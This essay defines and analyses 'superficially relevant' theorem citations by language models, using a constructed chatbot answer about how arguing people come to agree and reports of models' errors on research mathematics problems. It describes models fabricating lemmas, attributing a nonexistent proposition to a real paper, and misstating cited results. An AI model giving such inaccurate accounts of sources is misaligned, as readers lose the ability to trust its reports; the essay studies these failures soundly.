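# Superficially relevant citations from language models: real theorems that do not bear on the question

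## What a superficially relevant citation is

A superficially relevant citation is a real theorem, result or field of study that appears in an answer and shares words with the question but does not help answer it. People produce such citations, and language models can too. They fit most easily into answers to open-ended questions, which don't specify what an answer has to look like.

Here is a constructed example. Someone asks a chatbot, "Under what conditions do people who argue long enough come to agree?" and gets this answer:

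> Several deep results are relevant here. Banach's fixed-point theorem shows that when every round of a process brings positions closer together by a fixed proportion, the process settles on a single point. Aumann's agreement theorem shows that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot agree to disagree once their opinions are common knowledge. Ergodic theory describes how a system reaches the same long-run average wherever it started.

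The answer reads well, the three theorems it cites are real, and its one-line summaries of them are roughly right. A reader who didn't know the theorems might think mathematicians had already settled the question.

All three results are linked to the question by vocabulary, which leaves open whether any of them helps with people arguing. Aumann's theorem has "agreement" in its name, the noun form of the question's verb, and it concerns people, though rather idealised ones. Ergodic theory matches "long enough" because it deals with the long run. Banach's theorem shares no important word with the question until someone paraphrases the question. English speakers say that people who come to agree "converge", mathematicians say the same of a sequence of points approaching a fixed point, and a "position" can be a place in space or a stance in a debate. Even "under what conditions" sounds like a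 request for a theorem, because theorems come with conditions.

### Models, theorems and open-ended questions

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time, and that writes by making such predictions over and over. Developers then train it further so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. The text it learned from includes a great deal of mathematics, so a famous theorem's name, with a serviceable sentence to go with it, costs the model very little. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, named two things that one can be confident models are good at, and knowing a lot of mathematics was one of them. (The other was speed.)

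A theorem is a statement that someone has proved, usually of the form "if these conditions hold, then this conclusion follows." The conditions are called hypotheses. In Pythagoras's theorem, the hypothesis is that a triangle on a flat surface has a right angle, and the conclusion is that the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest. Without a right angle, the conclusion is false. The theorem doesn't apply to a love triangle either, but for a different reason. A love triangle has no sides or angles to measure, and shares only the word "triangle" with the theorem.

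An open-ended question, such as "what explains X?", has no fixed form of answer. By contrast, an answer to "prove or disprove P" must be a proof or a disproof of P, so a reader who receives three theorem names with a sentence on each can see at once that the answer is neither. The same response to the question about arguing doesn't look incomplete, because that question asks for conditions and the response contains many.

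### Three conditions

A citation is superficially relevant when all of the following hold.

1. *The result is real.* The theorem or field exists, and a reader can look it up.
2. *It overlaps in topic with the question.* The two share words or subject matter.
3. *It does not bear on the question.* A result bears on a question when, with independently supported premises, it helps to establish an answer or rule one out.

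Whether the theorem is real is the easiest of these conditions to check, since a search will usually settle it. This condition excludes fabricated citations. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, found such citations among the faults in accounts of models' failed proofs, along with real theorems applied where their hypotheses do not hold. The overlap requirement excludes plain non sequiturs. If the chatbot had cited the four-colour theorem, which is about colouring maps, in answer to the question about arguing, the reader would have been puzzled but not misled.

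Bearing is the difficult part of the definition, because almost any theorem will yield almost any conclusion if someone is free to add assumptions. For example, Pythagoras's theorem has consequences for love triangles if affection between three people obeys the geometry of right triangles, but the only reason to assume that is a wish to use the theorem. A premise is "independently supported" when there is some other reason to believe it, such as an observation or a separate argument.

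By this definition, whether a citation is superficially relevant also depends on the question, so a list of results that is useful for one request may be useless for another. In *Large Language Models in Math*, the mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) describes a case where he wanted topical overlap. Some work in algebraic geometry had suggested to him that every finite connected graph (a network of points joined by lines) should have a certain natural space of polynomials attached to it. The dimension of that space should equal the number of the graph's spanning trees, the ways of keeping just enough lines to hold the network together. Something like that is hard to find by keyword, but a model searching by meaning got him very close to it almost immediately. He uses such searches to find *potentially* relevant papers, then reads the papers and follows their citations himself. If he had asked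 why the space exists, the same titles without further explanation would not have helped him.

The three conditions apply to the text of an answer, not to what went on inside the model or person who wrote it. An answer can reach a true conclusion and still contain a superficially relevant citation, as when a student gets the right result but cites a theorem that played no part in the argument.

### Why a field is harder to fault than a theorem

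Ergodic theory is the hardest of the three names in the constructed answer to dispute, because it is a whole field and has no single set of hypotheses to check. That doesn't make it a better choice. Banach's theorem is a single statement with hypotheses, so a sceptic can ask what the points are when the theorem is applied to an argument, how to measure the distance between them, and whether each round shrinks that distance as the theorem requires. These questions have answers, though the answers may show that the theorem doesn't apply.

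Ergodic theory contains many theorems with different hypotheses and conclusions, so naming the field doesn't assert anything a reader can check. An answer that stops there leaves the reader to choose a theorem. If the chosen theorem doesn't help, another might. Ruling out the whole field would mean going through all of it, which no reader will do to check the last sentence of a chatbot's reply.

Pixton describes a milder version of the same reversal. He often uses a model to check his own statements, which works well when the reply shows that he missed something simple. But when the reply is a longer argument that the statement is true, perhaps one that uses deep results from the literature, he has to check the model's work, and he doesn't always think that is worth the effort.

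If an answer to a question about disagreement names ergodic theory but no particular result, it is reasonable to complain that the answer gives the reader nothing that helps. It would be rash to claim that nothing in ergodic theory could ever help. If the writer states a particular theorem, readers should judge that theorem rather than the field.

### Where mathematicians meet the difficulty

No published study appears to measure how often models cite real theorems that do not bear on the question. Mathematicians and others have posted about similar experiences with models, but none of their accounts describes a clear case.

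*Capabilities and limits of AI on MathOverflow* (December 2024) gives the closest account. In it, a computer scientist who studies AI described pasting about 15 unanswered questions from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematics, into OpenAI's o1 model. The model solved one question and gave a useful lead on another. A few of the other answers were wrong, and many more contained plausible arguments outside the computer scientist's own areas, who gave up trying to check them. After a while, o1 seemed to the computer scientist like a gifted but overconfident colleague who hears a problem, announces "that obviously follows from compactness and Hilbert's work", and has to rush off when anyone asks for an explanation.

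Compactness is a property of some spaces, and Hilbert's work spans decades of papers in several fields. The colleague names both topics but asserts nothing about either, which is the same problem as with "ergodic theory". The simile describes the behaviour very well, but it is weak evidence, because the post reproduces no answer in which o1 cited compactness or Hilbert, and o1 is by now an old model.

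In early December 2025, the philosopher Alexander Pruss asked Google's Gemini whether a strengthened form of Cantor's theorem can be proved without the Axiom of Choice, an exchange he describes in *Using general purpose LLMs to help with set theory questions* (2025). Cantor's theorem is that any set has more subsets than members. The Axiom of Choice lets a mathematician pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking them. Gemini produced what looked like a proof, but one step needed more explanation, and the explanation relied on Choice without stating it. When Pruss objected, Gemini's reply conceded the point and added that the step needed only a weaker, widely accepted version of the axiom. Pruss called this "true, but irrelevant".

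Weaker versions of Choice exist, mathematicians widely accept them, and they are closely related to the topic. But their popularity doesn't help someone who has ruled Choice out and wants to know what remains provable. The example is imperfect because Pruss had asked whether a proof exists, which is a question with a fixed form, and the model raised the irrelevant fact to defend one step when challenged. A superficially relevant citation is part of the answer itself. Pruss was also using default settings, and he later added that Gemini 3 Pro had answered another of his set theory questions correctly.

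MathOverflow's *Gen AI policy* has a broader criticism, that generated answers often contain too much noise because they explain every detail "no matter how relevant". This covers theorems that do not bear on the question, as well as other irrelevant details.

Other reports describe models that state mathematics better than they use it. In the August 2025 version of *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton wrote that models did fairly well on a first question about a subject he knew, reciting the standard definitions and mostly true facts, but became thoroughly confused after a follow-up or two. Abram, one of the two writers on AI risk debating in Tsvi's dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, had a similar experience with category theory, the study of mathematical structures through the maps between them. He found no flaws in a model's explanations when he used it as an interactive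 textbook, but it made basic mistakes on questions slightly unlike the textbook ones. He had not tried this with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Both men are describing errors, but every sentence in a superficially relevant citation can be true.

In his newer account, Pixton links the difficulty to the form of the question. He wrote in August 2026 that many of the problems he works on are requests such as "come up with a good formula for X", and another of his examples asks for a nice way to describe the cohomology of some space Y. Models seem to have some trouble with these compared with "prove or disprove P". Such requests are open-ended but not vague. Y and its cohomology, an algebraic record of features such as its holes, are both exactly defined, but the request leaves open which description would count as nice.

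Models were already capable at mathematics at the time. Gowers was writing in the same month, a few days after OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major problems. One was whether there is a non-sofic group, which is roughly an infinite system of symmetries that finite systems cannot approximate. Gowers had gathered from talks that this was among the most important unsolved problems in group theory. The problem also has a fixed form, since the solver must either produce such a group or prove that there are none.

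Gowers tentatively guesses that models have an advantage where the best method is to try many ideas, not necessarily very new ones, until one works. This method requires a way to recognize when an idea has worked. The definition of a sofic group provides a test for a proposed example, even if the checking is hard. There is no such test for "a good formula", which may be part of the difficulty Pixton runs into, though neither mathematician makes the connection.

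Pixton does not say what form the trouble takes. A model asked for a good formula for X might respond with a string of famous theorems, but his remark would fit equally well if the model returned an ugly formula, a wrong one, or a good formula for something easier than X.

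## When a theorem bears on a question

*Trust, relevance, and arguments*, a paper on argumentation, gives the example of two people debating whether the moon affects the tides when a third remarks that a full moon over the sea at high tide is a lovely sight. The remark mentions the moon, the sea and the tide, so its subject matter is almost the same as the debate's, but it supports neither side. Nobody would mistake it for evidence, because everyone can see that the moon's looks have nothing to do with its pull. An irrelevant citation of Banach's theorem is harder to dismiss for a reader who doesn't know the theorem.

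### Subject and use

Long before there were chatbots, librarians had to distinguish between works that share a topic with a question and works that help answer it, since they have to decide where to file things. In a 1968 book, Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who also worked as a librarian, imagined two indexes of the same writings. As White (2019) explains in *Patrick Wilson*, one index lists each work under its subject, and the other lists it under the subject it would most help someone to study. Wilson's example was a researcher interested in how young children form concepts, who might get no help from writings on that subject and a lot from writings on chimpanzees. Libraries have built many indexes of the first kind, but no librarian has built one of the second. White points out that indexers would have to read everything and guess what each work might one day be useful for.

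William Cooper, Wilson's colleague at Berkeley, published a definition of relevance in 1971 that doesn't mention subjects at all. He called it logical relevance. It is simplest for a yes-or-no question put to a computer that holds a store of sentences. Take the question "Is hydrogen a halogen?" (the halogens are a family of elements that includes chlorine) and a constructed store of three sentences:

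- Every halogen is in group 17 of the periodic table.
- Hydrogen is not in group 17.
- Hydrogen is the lightest element.

The two sentences about group 17 together entail the answer that hydrogen is not a halogen, which means the answer must be true if they are. Neither sentence entails it alone. Cooper calls a sentence logically relevant if it belongs to a set of sentences that entails an answer and would no longer do so if it lost any member. The sentence about lightness belongs to no such set in this store, even though it is about hydrogen.

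Wilson's 1973 account of what he called situational relevance drew on Cooper's but replaced entailment with evidence. In an example White adapts from Wilson, someone believes that their bank balance is at least $150, and would prefer that to any lower balance. Then their cheque for $175 bounces. This news makes the belief much less likely to be true, though it doesn't state the balance. It is relevant even if the person ignores the bank's messages, because Wilson treated relevance as a matter of logic that didn't depend on what anyone noticed.

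Wilson also required that the person prefer one state of affairs to another. A general definition of bearing has to drop this requirement, since people often ask questions without caring which answer is true. His allowance for evidence is worth keeping because, although a theorem is about as certain as anything gets, the link between its objects and people or planets is usually less certain, and this limits the certainty of any argument that relies on it.

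In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) treated talk as a cooperative activity, and one of the maxims he thought cooperative speakers follow is "Be relevant." Similarly, someone mixing ingredients for a cake doesn't expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth might be welcome later. The maxim doesn't define relevance, and Grice admitted that it concealed problems he found "exceedingly difficult".

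Grice's work does explain how a true statement can mislead. In another of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener assumes the remark about prison has a point and looks for it. In the same way, a correct summary of Banach's theorem, given in reply to a question about arguing, suggests that the theorem helps, even if it doesn't.

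### A first definition, and how to cheat it

Cooper's idea gives a first definition of bearing. Write T for a theorem, Q for a question and S for some set of other premises. *T bears on Q if S and T together entail an answer to Q, or exclude one, and S alone does not.*

Suppose someone asks whether a five-metre ladder will reach a window four metres up if its foot stands three metres from the wall. S contains the measurements and the fact that the wall is upright on level ground. By Pythagoras's theorem, the ladder just reaches, because 3² + 4² = 5².

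Cooper had a fixed store of sentences, but here anyone may choose S, so the problem with the love triangle returns. If the question is whether its two rivals will end up as friends, S can be the single premise "if Pythagoras's theorem is true, the rivals will become friends." Together with the theorem, this entails that they will, and a premise of the same form would work for any other theorem or question.

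The philosopher David Hitchcock has a condition that deals with this. In *Postscript (on evaluation of reasoning)*, Hitchcock (2017) counts a premise as relevant when it combines with other information to justify or refute a conclusion and is needed for the combination to do so. He adds that people must be able to determine the accuracy of the other information "independently of the conclusion". In the abstract of an earlier paper, Hitchcock (1992) requires only that the other information be potentially accurate. The made-up premise in the love triangle example would meet that weaker requirement, because the rivals might well become friends, but it isn't independent of the conclusion. Everyone already accepts Pythagoras's theorem, so the only way to check the premise is to find out whether the rivals become friends, and after that nobody needs the theorem.

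A more careful cheat can also get round this test. Suppose someone wants to know whether a shop is open, can see that its light is on, and knows that the light is on only during opening hours. They could take as a premise "if the four-colour theorem is true, the light is on." A glance at the window confirms this premise without settling on its own whether the shop is open, so the premise passes the test of independence, and the theorem now seems to bear on opening hours. But the glance shows that the light is on whether or not the theorem is true, so someone with the same evidence who had never heard of the theorem could still conclude that the shop is open. Whether a theorem bears on a question therefore depends on what the evidence for the premises would establish without the theorem, not only on how the premises are worded.

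### Theorems could not have been false

Another difficulty is that, by the first definition, no theorem bears on anything. S entails an answer if there is no possible situation in which S is true and the answer is false. A theorem T is true in every possible situation, so adding it to S rules out no further situations. S alone therefore entails everything that S and T entail together. In the ladder example, the measurements alone entail that the ladder reaches.

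This also rules out the made-up premise about the rivals, but for a bad reason. If the theorem can't be false, "if the theorem is true, the rivals will become friends" amounts to "the rivals will become friends", so S already contains the answer. Depending on how strictly one reads "entail", either every theorem bears on every question or none does.

One response is to change the logic. In *Some False Laws of Logic*, Plumwood argued that several widely used laws of implication are false because they let people suppress premises an argument needs, leaving premises that are not sufficient. Someone who agrees with her could insist on keeping Pythagoras's theorem among the premises about the ladder, even though it is necessarily true.

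Another response keeps the ordinary logic and looks at what people can work out. *Passages of Proof*, by Calude, Calude and Marcus, starts from the usual picture of a proof as a series of logical steps, each of which someone can check. These steps take effort, and citing a theorem saves having to prove it again.

The four-colour theorem shows how much work a citation can save. If a map is flat and each country is in one piece, it follows that four colours are enough. But to prove this in 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had to show that a smallest map needing five colours would contain one of 1,936 configurations, and then use a computer to show that every one of them could be reduced. Without the theorem, a printer with a complicated map would have to repeat all that or find a colouring by trial and error. For a map of six countries, trial and error takes a minute, so the theorem saves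 almost no work.

The definition that works combines this with the lesson of the shop example. *A theorem bears on a question when someone can give an argument in which the theorem supplies a step towards or against an answer, and the evidence for the other premises would not justify that step without the theorem.* The evidence doesn't have to make the answer certain, and re-proving the theorem doesn't count as doing without it. By this definition, Pythagoras's theorem bears on the question in the ladder example but not in the rivals example. In the ladder example, someone with only the measurements can't get from two of the lengths to the third without the theorem.

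Because this definition refers to arguments that people can give, a verdict that a theorem does not bear on a question is always provisional, since somebody may later find such an argument. Whether a theorem bears on a question also depends a little on what people can work out unaided, as with the six-country map. This is untidy, but under a definition that assumed unlimited reasoning, every theorem would be useless.

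### Agreement without a conversation

The constructed question in the previous section was "Under what conditions do people who argue long enough come to agree?" A theorem can answer this more easily than "Will they agree?", because its hypotheses can serve as the conditions, and nobody has to show that any particular people meet them. The answer still requires some reason to think that the objects in the theorem correspond to people, opinions and arguments.

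*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who each assign a probability to some event. Their priors are the probabilities they start with, and their posteriors are the probabilities they hold after each has received some private information. Aumann proved that if the two have the same priors, and their posteriors for the event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because each person must know both posteriors, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end.

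Aumann gave a small example to show that two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. There are four equally likely cases, and the event happens in cases 1 and 4. One person, here called Ruth, can tell only whether the true case is one of the first two or one of the last two. The other, Sam, can tell only whether it is case 4. The true case is 1. Ruth, who has narrowed it down to 1 or 2, gives the event a probability of 1/2, while Sam, who has narrowed it down to 1, 2 or 3, gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, but they can still disagree because Sam doesn't know that Ruth knows his. For all he knows, it is case 3, and then Ruth would think it might be case 4 and wouldn't know whether his number was 1/3 or 1.

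Aumann's theorem does not describe people arguing. It applies to people whose opinions are already common knowledge, however they became so. In his closing remarks, Aumann sketched a process in which two people repeatedly tell each other their posteriors and revise them, and he wrote that this would continue until the posteriors were equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) supplied the details in *We Can't Disagree Forever*. If two people have the same priors and each can distinguish only finitely many cases, this process brings them to a common posterior.

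Ruth announces 1/2. Sam learns nothing from this, because she would have said 1/2 in any of the four cases. Sam then announces 1/3, which makes it common knowledge that it isn't case 4, though Ruth already knew that. Ruth announces 1/2 again. In case 3 she would now have said 0, so Sam concludes that it is case 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2.

"Long enough" therefore means a finite number of rounds, though the number can be very large. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number n, two people can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 rounds and agree only in round n.

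Agreement also does not mean that the two have pooled what they know. Suppose Ruth looks at one of two fair coins, Sam looks at the other, and each gives the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, neither learns anything from the other's answer, and they agree immediately and permanently. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether the coins matched. Exchanging probabilities can therefore lead to a different result from sharing the information, but Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare.

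These results partly answer the question about arguing. They give one set of conditions under which one kind of exchange ends in agreement. They also imply that if two people revise their probabilities correctly, and those probabilities are common knowledge and still differ, the two can't have started from the same priors. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily", which might count against the view that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. He didn't think this was conclusive, since people may also suspect one another of systematic errors.

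The theorem's connection to an ordinary argument is still weak. Ruth and Sam exchange numbers and never give a reason, and it would be hard to show that two people quarrelling about politics started with the same priors. But the chatbot's sentence about Aumann is fairly good, because it included the conditions and a reader could have learned one answer from it. It left out the fact that the theorem doesn't involve arguing, however long the argument lasts.

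### Agreement by averaging

Aumann cited Morris DeGroot's *Reaching a consensus* (1974), which represents each person's opinion as a number. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions, including their own, where the weights represent trust. Nobody has to reason about what anyone else knows.

In a made-up example, Ruth gives a weight of 0.7 to her own opinion and 0.3 to Sam's, while Sam gives 0.4 to Ruth's and 0.6 to his own. Ruth's opinion starts at 0 and Sam's at 1.

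| Round | Ruth | Sam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.444 | 0.027 |

If Ruth's opinion is x and Sam's is y, their next opinions are 0.7x + 0.3y and 0.4x + 0.6y. Their next opinions differ by 0.3(y − x), so each round multiplies the gap by 0.3. The sum 4x + 3y never changes. It starts at 3, and once both hold the same opinion c it equals 7c, so they settle at 3/7, or about 0.43.

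With other weights, Ruth and Sam may never agree. If they trust only themselves, their opinions never change. If each fully adopts the other's opinion, they swap 0 and 1 forever. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give an example with three people, here called A, B and C. C gives no weight to A's opinion but some to B's, and B gives some to A's. When A starts at 1 and the others at 0, C stays at 0 in round one and reaches 1/8 in round two, and all three eventually settle at 3/11. In general, a group reaches consensus from every set of starting opinions exactly when, after some number of rounds, at least one person's starting opinion has some weight in everyone's current opinion.

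The theorem directly answers the question for people who average, but it is not evidence about whether people do. Some empirical work has found that averaging is a better description of how people learn from one another than the exact revision of probabilities that Aumann's theorem assumes. Because this finding comes from studying people, it is the kind of independent support a bridge needs. The support is only partial, since real people also give reasons and change whom they trust.

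This model also makes the chatbot's mention of ergodic theory partly relevant. The mathematician Krause describes a result called the ergodic theorem for Markov chains, which are processes that move at random between states with fixed probabilities. If there is some number of steps in which the chain can get from any state to any other, then the long-run probability of being in each state doesn't depend on where the chain started. The same grid of numbers can represent either the probabilities of moving between states or weights of trust.

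Applied to trust, this means that Ruth and Sam end up with the same opinion, a mixture of 4/7 of her starting opinion and 3/7 of his. But the chatbot had summarised ergodic theory as being about systems that reach the same long-run average wherever they started. Anyone who applied that summary to opinions would wrongly conclude that Ruth and Sam's starting opinions don't affect where they settle. They settle at 4/7 if Ruth starts at 1 and Sam at 0, but at 3/7 if those starting opinions are swapped.

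### Finding something for Banach's theorem to apply to

Banach's fixed-point theorem applies to a rule that moves the points of a space, when the space has no points missing and the rule always brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. The theorem says that the rule leaves exactly one point where it is, and that applying the rule repeatedly from any starting point leads to that point.

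To use this theorem, someone has to decide what the points are. The theorem doesn't apply under the obvious choice, where each point is a pair of opinions, Ruth's and Sam's, and the rule is one round of averaging. If both hold 0.2, averaging leaves them at 0.2, and if both hold 0.9, it leaves them at 0.9. Every consensus is therefore a fixed point, but a rule that meets the hypotheses of Banach's theorem has only one. Averaging fails the hypothesis about distance, because it leaves those two consensuses exactly as far apart as they were.

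The theorem does apply to the *gap* between the opinions. Each round multiplies the gap by 0.3, so the distance between any two gaps shrinks by the same factor, and the only gap the rule leaves unchanged is zero. The gap therefore shrinks towards zero. This doesn't show that the opinions settle, because they could in principle keep moving together. Proving that they settle also requires the fact that each new opinion lies between the two old ones, and finding where they settle requires 4x + 3y.

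With the right argument connecting it to the question, Banach's theorem is relevant, but only slightly, because repeatedly multiplying a number by 0.3 obviously brings it towards zero.

Banach's theorem is more useful for a version of the model in which people cling to their starting opinions. Suppose that in every round Ruth and Sam each give half the weight to their starting opinion and half to the average they would otherwise have adopted. Each round then brings any two possible pairs of opinions closer together, so Banach's theorem applies to the pairs themselves, and there is exactly one resting point, with Ruth at 3/17 and Sam at 13/17. This process, in the chatbot's phrase, "settles on a single point", but at that point Ruth and Sam permanently disagree.

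The chatbot named no points, no distance and no rule, so its citation of Banach's theorem was no help by itself. Someone who supplies all three can make the theorem bear on the question, but may find that it supports the opposite of what the answer implied.

### Degrees of bearing

Results can help with a question to very different degrees. This table uses the question about arguing throughout.

| Kind of connection | Example |
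|---|---|
| Full answer | The condition on whose opinion reaches whom, if the people in question average with fixed weights |
| Partial answer | Aumann's theorem, with the process that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis added |
| Tool | Banach's theorem, applied to the gap |
| Analogy | Two blocks of metal in contact approach the same temperature |
| Shared vocabulary | The argument principle |

The argument principle is a real theorem about complex numbers. The "argument" of a complex number is an angle, and the principle relates how this angle changes around a closed curve to how a function behaves inside the curve. It does not bear on a question about arguments in the sense of reasoning, because the two share only the word.

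Under the surviving definition, an analogy doesn't bear on the question, even when it leads someone to a result that does. Thinking about the metal blocks, for example, might usefully suggest that opinions average out as temperatures do, and so lead someone to DeGroot's rule. But the blocks are not evidence about people. The rule needs support from elsewhere, and with that support the argument doesn't need the blocks. An answer that openly presents the blocks as an analogy doesn't mislead anyone.

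A theorem doesn't have a permanent place in the table either. Before anyone thought of the gap, Banach's theorem belonged in the bottom row.

### Useful citations that look off topic

A citation can also be useful when its topic barely overlaps with that of the citing paper. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) had a language model grade the references in 250 computer science papers. The model read the full citing paper and each reference's title and abstract, then graded the reference from 0 (different field) to 5 (same research problem). Only 51% of the 9,204 references chosen by human authors scored 3 or higher, compared with 86% and 88% of those in lists of the same length from the two best automatic systems.

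Many of the references with poor grades were there for good reasons. The paper that introduced Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, got a 1 as a reference in work on fine-tuning. So did the paper on PyTorch, a widely used software library, in work on simulating the risks of language models. Sahu and colleagues describe citations like these as common and "typically well-motivated". Readers need to know about Adam to understand how the researchers trained their model, which the paper has to explain even if that isn't its main question.

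Some of the low grades may have been fair. The human authors cited themselves or a co-author about 2.5 times as often as the best systems did, and Sahu and colleagues think reference lists in which nearly half the entries score so low are hard to defend. But their figures come from a single model's ratings, which were not checked against human ratings and did not take into account the sentence in which each citation appeared.

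The high grades don't prove that the chosen papers were useful. The judge's instructions included "topical overlap" among the criteria, and both of the best systems chose papers at least partly by how similar their text was to the citing paper's. A system that picks by similarity will do well with a judge that rewards it, and so could a superficially relevant citation.

White describes a much older example of the same mismatch. In 1955 Eugene Garfield, who pioneered the indexing of papers by what they cite, looked at 23 papers that had cited Hans Selye's "The general adaptation syndrome", a classic of endocrinology. The papers provided evidence for Selye's theory from a variety of fields, but Garfield found none of them under "Adaptation" in the medical index *Index Medicus*.

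## How it differs from other citation errors

A citation can also fail for reasons that have little to do with bearing. Here are five related errors, as they might look in constructed answers to the question about arguing:

- *A fabricated citation.* "By the Lindqvist–Okafor theorem, any two people who debate weekly will agree within a year." There is no such theorem.
- *A real source credited with something it does not say.* "Aumann proved that people who argue long enough come to agree." His theorem isn't about arguing.
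- *A misapplied theorem.* "Ruth and Sam average their opinions, so by Banach's theorem they end at the same point wherever they start." Pairs of opinions don't meet the theorem's hypotheses, and the conclusion is false.
- *An unproved premise presented as standard.* "It is well known that discussion brings opinions closer together."
- *A swapped problem.* An answer works out when people who average their opinions will agree, and doesn't mention that the question was about arguing.

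An unproved premise or a swapped problem may come without any citation. Both belong in the comparison because, like a superficially relevant citation, they can produce an answer that sounds expert but doesn't settle the reader's question.

Models have made all five errors in mathematical proofs. The best descriptions come from mathematicians who gave models research questions and reviewed the results.

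### Two rounds of marked proofs

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) gave models ten questions from their own research. The eleven mathematicians had already proved the answers, each in roughly five pages or less, and had tried to pick questions whose answers weren't online. On 4 and 5 February 2026 they put the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, using one prompt that allowed web search and another that discouraged it. The contributor of each question, who knew the right answer, then wrote a short post-mortem on the best answers. These post-mortems describe errors but don't count them.

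A more formal round followed in June. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and got 39 solutions. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone. The others were harnesses, university teams' programs that call public models many times. Two or three expert referees marked each solution without knowing which system it came from. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution.

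### Sources that do not exist, or do not say it

The clearest fabricated citations in the first round came in answers to Andrew Blumberg's question in algebraic topology. In several runs the models cited nonexistent lemmas by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and in one run a model made up an entire paper and credited the result to it. The lemma citations are only partly made up, since the three are real mathematicians who have written on the subject.

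A very short sketch of a proof for Martin Hairer's question turned out to be online already, in a note he had posted on his homepage some time earlier. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited the note and claimed that it contained a detailed proof. The note was real, written by an expert, and on exactly the right subject, but it did not contain a detailed proof.

In a more extreme case from the second batch, Larry Guth asked for a proof of a statement about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to that statement and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper exists but contains no such theorem. One referee wrote that the submission "trivially deduced the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated."

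If Guth's paper had contained the proposition, the citation would have settled the question. Invented results tend to be like this, because a model that makes up a theorem can make up the one it needs. In another solution that Abouzaid and colleagues describe, the two key lemmas were missing from the sources cited for them, and a slightly weaker version of one lemma is a form of an open conjecture. By contrast, a superficially relevant citation points to a real result that doesn't help answer the question.

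Misreporting can also be slight. One second-batch problem asked whether a heat equation with random noise has at most one long-run distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real result that holds at *almost* every point (everywhere outside a negligible set) but reported it as holding at every point. It had identified the stronger statement as the key point in its solution, so the wrong citation bypassed the whole difficulty of the problem. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake.

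A milder error is to cite the right theorem but give the wrong location for it. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) warns that, without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro will often give a plausible but incorrect location when asked where a theorem appears. This wastes the reader's time but doesn't damage the argument.

### Theorems whose hypotheses fail

A Möbius band is a strip of paper given a half twist and joined at the ends. Richard Schwartz published a proof in 2025 that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. The theorem assumes that paper can bend but not stretch.

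For the second batch, Schwartz posed a variant in which the strip consists of triangles, and the map that puts it into space shortens one edge of each triangle and lengthens the other two. A system from Princeton, whose run also had technical faults, applied the paper theorem directly to this variant. The theorem doesn't cover it because the triangles stretch.

Schwartz's theorem was still an excellent lead. The other three systems solved the problem by adapting his *proof* to stretchy triangles, though two of them did not cite him. A misapplied theorem can therefore be very close to what the question needs, even though the theorem itself proves nothing in the new setting.

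In another example from the first-round post-mortems, some attempts at Shmuel Weinberger's question used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number used to describe a shape. Under this rule, a shape that covers another three times has three times the other's Euler characteristic. The rule is true for finite shapes but false for some infinite ones, including the kind relevant here.

Someone who misapplies a theorem has to say, or at least make clear, which things in the question correspond to the theorem's objects. This stated correspondence, called a *bridge*, lets a reader check whether the theorem's hypotheses hold for those things. The Princeton system substituted a stretchy strip for Schwartz's paper one, which is specific enough for a reader to see the mistake. The chatbot that cited Banach's theorem never said what its points were. If it had replied "pairs of opinions" when pressed,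 its superficially relevant citation would have become a misapplied theorem, which would have been some progress because a reader could then have found the mistake.

### Premises nobody proved

Hairer asked whether shifting the Φ⁴₃ measure, which comes from quantum field theory, by a smooth function produces an equivalent measure. A probability measure assigns probabilities to sets of outcomes, and two measures are *equivalent* if the same sets have probability zero under both. The shifted measure is not equivalent to the original. In some attempts, the model assumed that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to a simpler one, the free field measure. The corresponding claim is true in two dimensions but false in three, the case Hairer asked about. The model then reasoned correctly from the false premise to the wrong answer.

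Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this "premise smuggling". When they gave the question to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one answer stated the same false equivalence and added: "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The sentence does the work of a citation but gives the reader nothing to look up. (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also attribute this wording to the model in Hairer's post-mortem, where it doesn't appear. People credit sources with things they don't say, too.)

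This makes the false equivalence as hard to check as the mention of ergodic theory in the constructed answer about arguing. But everything after the false equivalence relied on it, whereas deleting the sentence on ergodic theory would change nothing else in that answer.

### An easier problem

Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain whose long-run probabilities match a formula that uses "interpolation" versions of two families of polynomials. She ruled out chains that use those polynomials to set their moves. The best answers used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard recipe that can produce a chain for any target formula, but it uses the formula to set the moves, which she had ruled out. Another common response was to drop the word "interpolation" and solve the problem for the ordinary polynomials. Williams and two co-authors had already published that solution.

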